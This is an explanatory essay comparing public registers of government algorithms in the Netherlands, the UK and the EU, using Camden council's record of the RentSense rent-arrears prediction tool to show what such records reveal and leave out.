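The Dutch register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). An entry describes what an algorithm is for, its legal basis, the data it uses, how people are involved and who supplied it. Many entries describe software that follows fixed rules, so the total is not a count of AI systems.

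On June 5, 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries and 513 member organizations. Entries had grown by 40% since the previous July and membership by 9%, so most of the new entries probably came from organizations that had already joined.

Of the 342 Dutch municipalities, 195 had published entries, 89 had joined without publishing any, and 58 had not joined. In February 2024, only the four largest cities and about forty other municipalities had entries. Those four cities still have far more than any other municipality, with 69 for Amsterdam, 45 for Utrecht, 43 for The Hague and 28 for Rotterdam. A typical municipality with published entries has three.

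Larger municipalities do not always publish more, though. Schiermonnikoog, an island with about 1,000 residents, has published an entry, while Zwolle, Maastricht and Dordrecht, each with more than 100,000, have published none. Asten, with about 17,000 residents, has 13 entries, and Eindhoven, more than ten times as large, has six. Eindhoven is unlikely to use fewer algorithms than Asten, so it is more likely that someone in Asten took registering its algorithms seriously.

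A missing entry is therefore hard to interpret. Of the 25 regional public health services, 22 had not joined. They may use no algorithms worth listing, or they may never have checked whether they do.

### What the Court of Audit found

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organizations which AI systems they used, had tried or were trying. They reported 433, of which 22 (5%) were in the register, according to *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). That percentage somewhat overstates the gap, because most of the 433 were experiments or had been shut down, and the rules did not require every system to be listed. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in regular use, the register would have covered only 18% of those.

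Many organizations also didn't know what risks their AI systems posed. Of the 287 systems in use or on trial, 132 had a documented risk assessment, 81 had none, and for the other 74 the organizations didn't know whether one existed. The organizations reported these figures themselves and the auditors did not check them, so the true position may have been worse. One interviewee worried that ordinary software from a supplier could contain AI without the buyer noticing. An organization can't register a system it doesn't know it has, and a small municipality that buys nearly all its software is more likely to have this problem than a ministry.

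The register has grown since then. It held 675 entries on January 1, 2025, according to a letter from the Dutch government, less than half the June 2026 total. Some deadlines have slipped, however. According to the Open State Foundation's *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel* (2024), every ministry promised in 2023 to have the register fully up to date in 2025. The foundation also found no sign of a planned transparency law. In a plan the Dutch government (2025) sent to parliament, the ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and one planned to finish registering its other "impactful" algorithms only by the end of 2026. The Court of Audit has not published a comparable count since, so it isn't clear what share of central government's AI is now listed.

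### The British standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that public bodies fill in for each tool, and the government publishes the completed records on one website. The government introduced the form in November 2021 and made it mandatory for its departments in February 2024. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out the rules, which also cover arm's-length bodies, such as the prison service, that provide public services or regularly deal with the public.

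These bodies must record a tool once it reaches the pilot stage if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. Whether a tool needs a record depends more on its use than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text doesn't need a record if a department uses it to digitize an archive, but it needs one if the department uses it to read application forms, because people whose handwriting it reads poorly could be denied a service.

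The standard is only recommended for councils. To avoid a disproportionate burden, the policy exempts very small public bodies and those that don't serve the public directly. The government says it intends to extend the requirement to more of the public sector, but has not yet done so.

Departments were slow to publish records. Computer Weekly reports that there were seven in March 2024, when government had hundreds of AI-related contracts. By January 2025 there were 33. The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) concluded that slow progress on transparency and standards was jeopardizing public trust, and asked the responsible department to report within six months on which departments were complying.

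Progress then sped up. The UK's Government Digital Service says in *Working in the open* that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March 2025. Its description of this as "a full picture" is too generous, because the deadline did not cover arm's-length bodies, tools adopted after March, or tools that departments had failed to identify. *Designing transparency for government AI* put the total at 125 records in spring 2026. The highest count, 136 records from 73 bodies, comes from Tesseract's independent project, *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*.

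Few UK councils have taken part. In June 2026 the organization filter in the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records* listed nine, while England alone has more than 300. A minister gave the same number in early 2025 and said that almost every council was looking at AI. Dutch municipalities also took part largely voluntarily, yet 57% of them have published. It is uncertain why the Dutch did so much better, but the memory of the benefits scandal and the expectation of a law probably helped.

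### What a Camden tenant can learn

One of the nine is Camden, a London borough whose tenants owed nearly £18 million in unpaid rent at the end of 2023. Camden piloted Mobysoft's RentSense, a tool that predicts which council tenants may not pay and gives housing officers a weekly list of people to contact. The council published a long and unusually candid record of the tool on January 28, 2025.

| A tenant's question | What the record answers |
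|---|---|
| Why does the council use it? | To find tenants in difficulty earlier and make better use of officers' time |
| What data does it use? | The date, type and amount of rent transactions, including housing benefit |
| Who decides whether to contact me? | A housing officer, who sees a reason such as a broken payment arrangement |
| How does it weigh my payments? | Unknown, because Mobysoft treats this as its intellectual property |
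| Which version of the model is it? | Unknown, because the supplier did not share it |
| How accurate is it? | "Typically 95%+," according to Mobysoft |
| Does it single out some groups? | The council planned to check, but the record gives no results |
| How do I appeal? | "Not applicable," because the tool produces a list and not a decision |

The accuracy figure doesn't show how well the tool finds tenants in difficulty. If 95% of tenants pay as expected in a given week, a program that predicted payment for everyone would be right 95% of the time but would never find anyone in difficulty. The record doesn't give figures for how many struggling tenants the tool misses or how many others it flags by mistake. It lists both errors as risks, and for these it relies partly on Mobysoft's own checks of its forecasts.

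Camden's plan for finding bias was sensible. The council would withhold data on characteristics such as ethnicity from the supplier, then compare the tool's lists with those data itself. This could reveal a pattern even though nobody at the council knows how the model works. A small council could do the same with a spreadsheet, if it has enough tenants. The pilot was supposed to last six months, but the record lists no update since its publication, so a tenant can't learn whether Camden did the comparison or kept the tool.

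A tenant who reads the record gets an email address and some good questions to ask, but the standard sets no deadline for the council to answer them.

The policy allows bodies to leave out information they could withhold under freedom of information law, including some commercial secrets. It warns them not to apply this exemption too broadly, and advises them to tell suppliers from the start that they expect openness. Camden planned to run a procurement exercise only after the pilot, so it had not yet used its best chance to bargain. A smaller council would have even less influence over a supplier that says it has more than 230 landlords as customers.

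### The EU database

The EU's AI Act will strengthen registration requirements. Article 71 requires the European Commission to run a database of high-risk systems, most of it open to the public, and Article 49 sets out who must register. The vendor registers its product before selling it. A public body that uses the product then registers that use, with summaries of its fundamental rights assessment and any required data protection assessment.

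A small public school that buys software to decide admissions has to check that the vendor has registered the product, and may not use it otherwise. The extra form the school fills in is short if it has already done its assessments. The vendor's entry should include instructions for use, which the school could read before buying. A private recruitment agency doesn't have to register, so a job applicant could look up a ranking tool but not the agencies that use it.

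The public won't see everything, because entries on police, migration and border control systems go into a restricted section, and systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally. These exceptions may protect investigations, but they also hide some of the uses that can do people the most harm.

Public bodies will have little to register before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027. The law requires vendors to register a product that serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, even if they decide it is exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in the 2026 amendments, but the final law kept it. The requirement matters because outsiders can challenge an exemption claim only if it is public.

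### When bodies classify their own systems

A register limited to high-risk systems depends on organizations admitting that their systems are high-risk. The Algemene Rekenkamer pointed out that Dutch organizations have an incentive to choose a lower classification, since it spares them the strict requirements. The organizations classed 155 of the 287 systems in use or on trial as minimal risk and only 30 as high risk. Three organizations with systems for comparing fingerprints each put theirs in a different category. They may have used the systems for different purposes, which can justify different classifications, but a reader who saw only the label couldn't tell whether they had.

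California's inventory has the same weakness. A 2023 law required the state's technology department to list the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, and the department depends on the agencies to report them. If every agency decides that its tools only assist staff and therefore don't count, the inventory will be empty, just as it would be if the agencies used no such tools.

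The Dutch register reduces this problem by accepting more than high-risk AI. In June 2026 it listed 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others. A municipality that wrongly puts a welfare tool in a lower category still discloses that the tool exists. Outsiders, such as journalists, can also compare a register with published contracts and question a council that paid for fraud detection software but listed nothing.

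### Whether anyone reads the entries

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened city AI registers in 2020, before the Dutch national register existed. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them that year in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, which treats the two cities as examples others could learn from. A city has a reason to run its AI systems well if residents can see which ones it uses and respond to them.

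Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, who had studied how governments use digital systems in welfare, pointed out in their reply, *Dutch Comfort*, that the registers covered only a limited number of systems. They also argued that registers make AI seem a normal part of city management and take the politics out of it, which encourages what they call "ethics theater." A neat entry about a welfare algorithm may lead people to discuss how well the city documented it rather than whether the city should use it at all.

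The objection about coverage is weaker now that Amsterdam has 69 entries in the national register. The objection about timing still applies. Camden completed its impact assessment in March 2024 but published its record ten months later, too late for tenants to influence whether the pilot went ahead.

There is little sign that ordinary residents read these entries. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, reports that British research found the public may not actively look for such information. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, found that when much is at stake, people prefer to get the information before or when they encounter the algorithm. A line in Camden's letter to a tenant in arrears would therefore help that tenant more than a page on a government website. The Government Digital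 Service says it examined in March 2026 whether the records increase understanding and trust, but its summary doesn't give the results.

Specialists are more likely to read the registers. Bagchi's *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (2025), published by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, used the national register, among other sources, to examine whether the ten largest municipalities followed privacy law when using algorithms. The Dutch government says that public authorities, supervisors and researchers increasingly use the register. The government has also used it to map tools that select people for checks, the kind of tool at the center of the benefits scandal.

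This is real use, but it favors large places. A campaign group with one researcher will examine Amsterdam before a town of 10,000. The town's residents may need the help more, because their municipality has fewer people to check its systems.

It is hard to find a clear case in which an outsider found a fault by reading a register entry and the public body then fixed it. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed the childcare scandal without a register. More recently, someone made a freedom of information request to English councils about their rent-prediction tools and the latest risk assessment. Wokingham Borough Council named RentSense and replied that "there is no risk assessment." Wigan Council also named RentSense and apparently answered "N/A" on risk. Neither council is among the nine in the British repository, so a reader would have found nothing there about their use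 of RentSense.

The requester had to know what to ask for, and a register could have helped with that. Anyone who has read Camden's record knows that RentSense exists, what its risks are and which questions Mobysoft won't answer. They can put those questions to every other council that uses it. No law requires Wokingham to act on the answer, but a local newspaper might report it.

### Extra work, or work saved

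Registers first add work, because someone has to find out which systems the organization uses, get answers from suppliers, write the entry and keep it current. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, says that smaller organizations more often lag behind on transparency because they have limited capacity to control new technology as well as use it. It has asked the new cabinet to invest in the register. Since July 2025, the British government has offered public bodies tailored sessions to help them map their tools and write records.

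Neighboring municipalities can share the work of writing register entries. The Dutch municipalities of Hillegom, Lisse and Teylingen share a single staff organization, and each has three entries. Blaricum, Eemnes and Laren also share staff, and each has two. The counts would match if one official wrote the same set of entries for all three municipalities in a group, but numbers this small would often match by chance.

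The saving could be much larger when many bodies buy the same product. If the 230 landlords that Mobysoft mentions each spent 16 hours on a record, the total would be 3,680 hours. If one landlord spent 16 hours and the other 229 each spent two hours adapting its text, the total would be 474 hours. As with the shared templates for American towns, copying requires no extra work from the original author. Wokingham could start with Camden's list of seven risks and complete a first risk assessment in an afternoon.

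However, copying an entry also copies its gaps. If Camden couldn't find out how the model works, 229 copies of its record won't include that information either. It would be better for Mobysoft to answer the technical questions once, in an entry that every customer could link to, as vendors of high-risk systems will have to do in the EU database. A supplier that can refuse to answer one council might find it harder to refuse if a national register showed a blank next to its name.

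Each landlord would still have to describe its own use. RentSense lets customers choose which rules are active and how much a tenant must owe before the tool counts the account as in arrears. A council that set that threshold at £20 would contact many more people than one that set it at £200, and its tenants could not learn its threshold from Camden's record.
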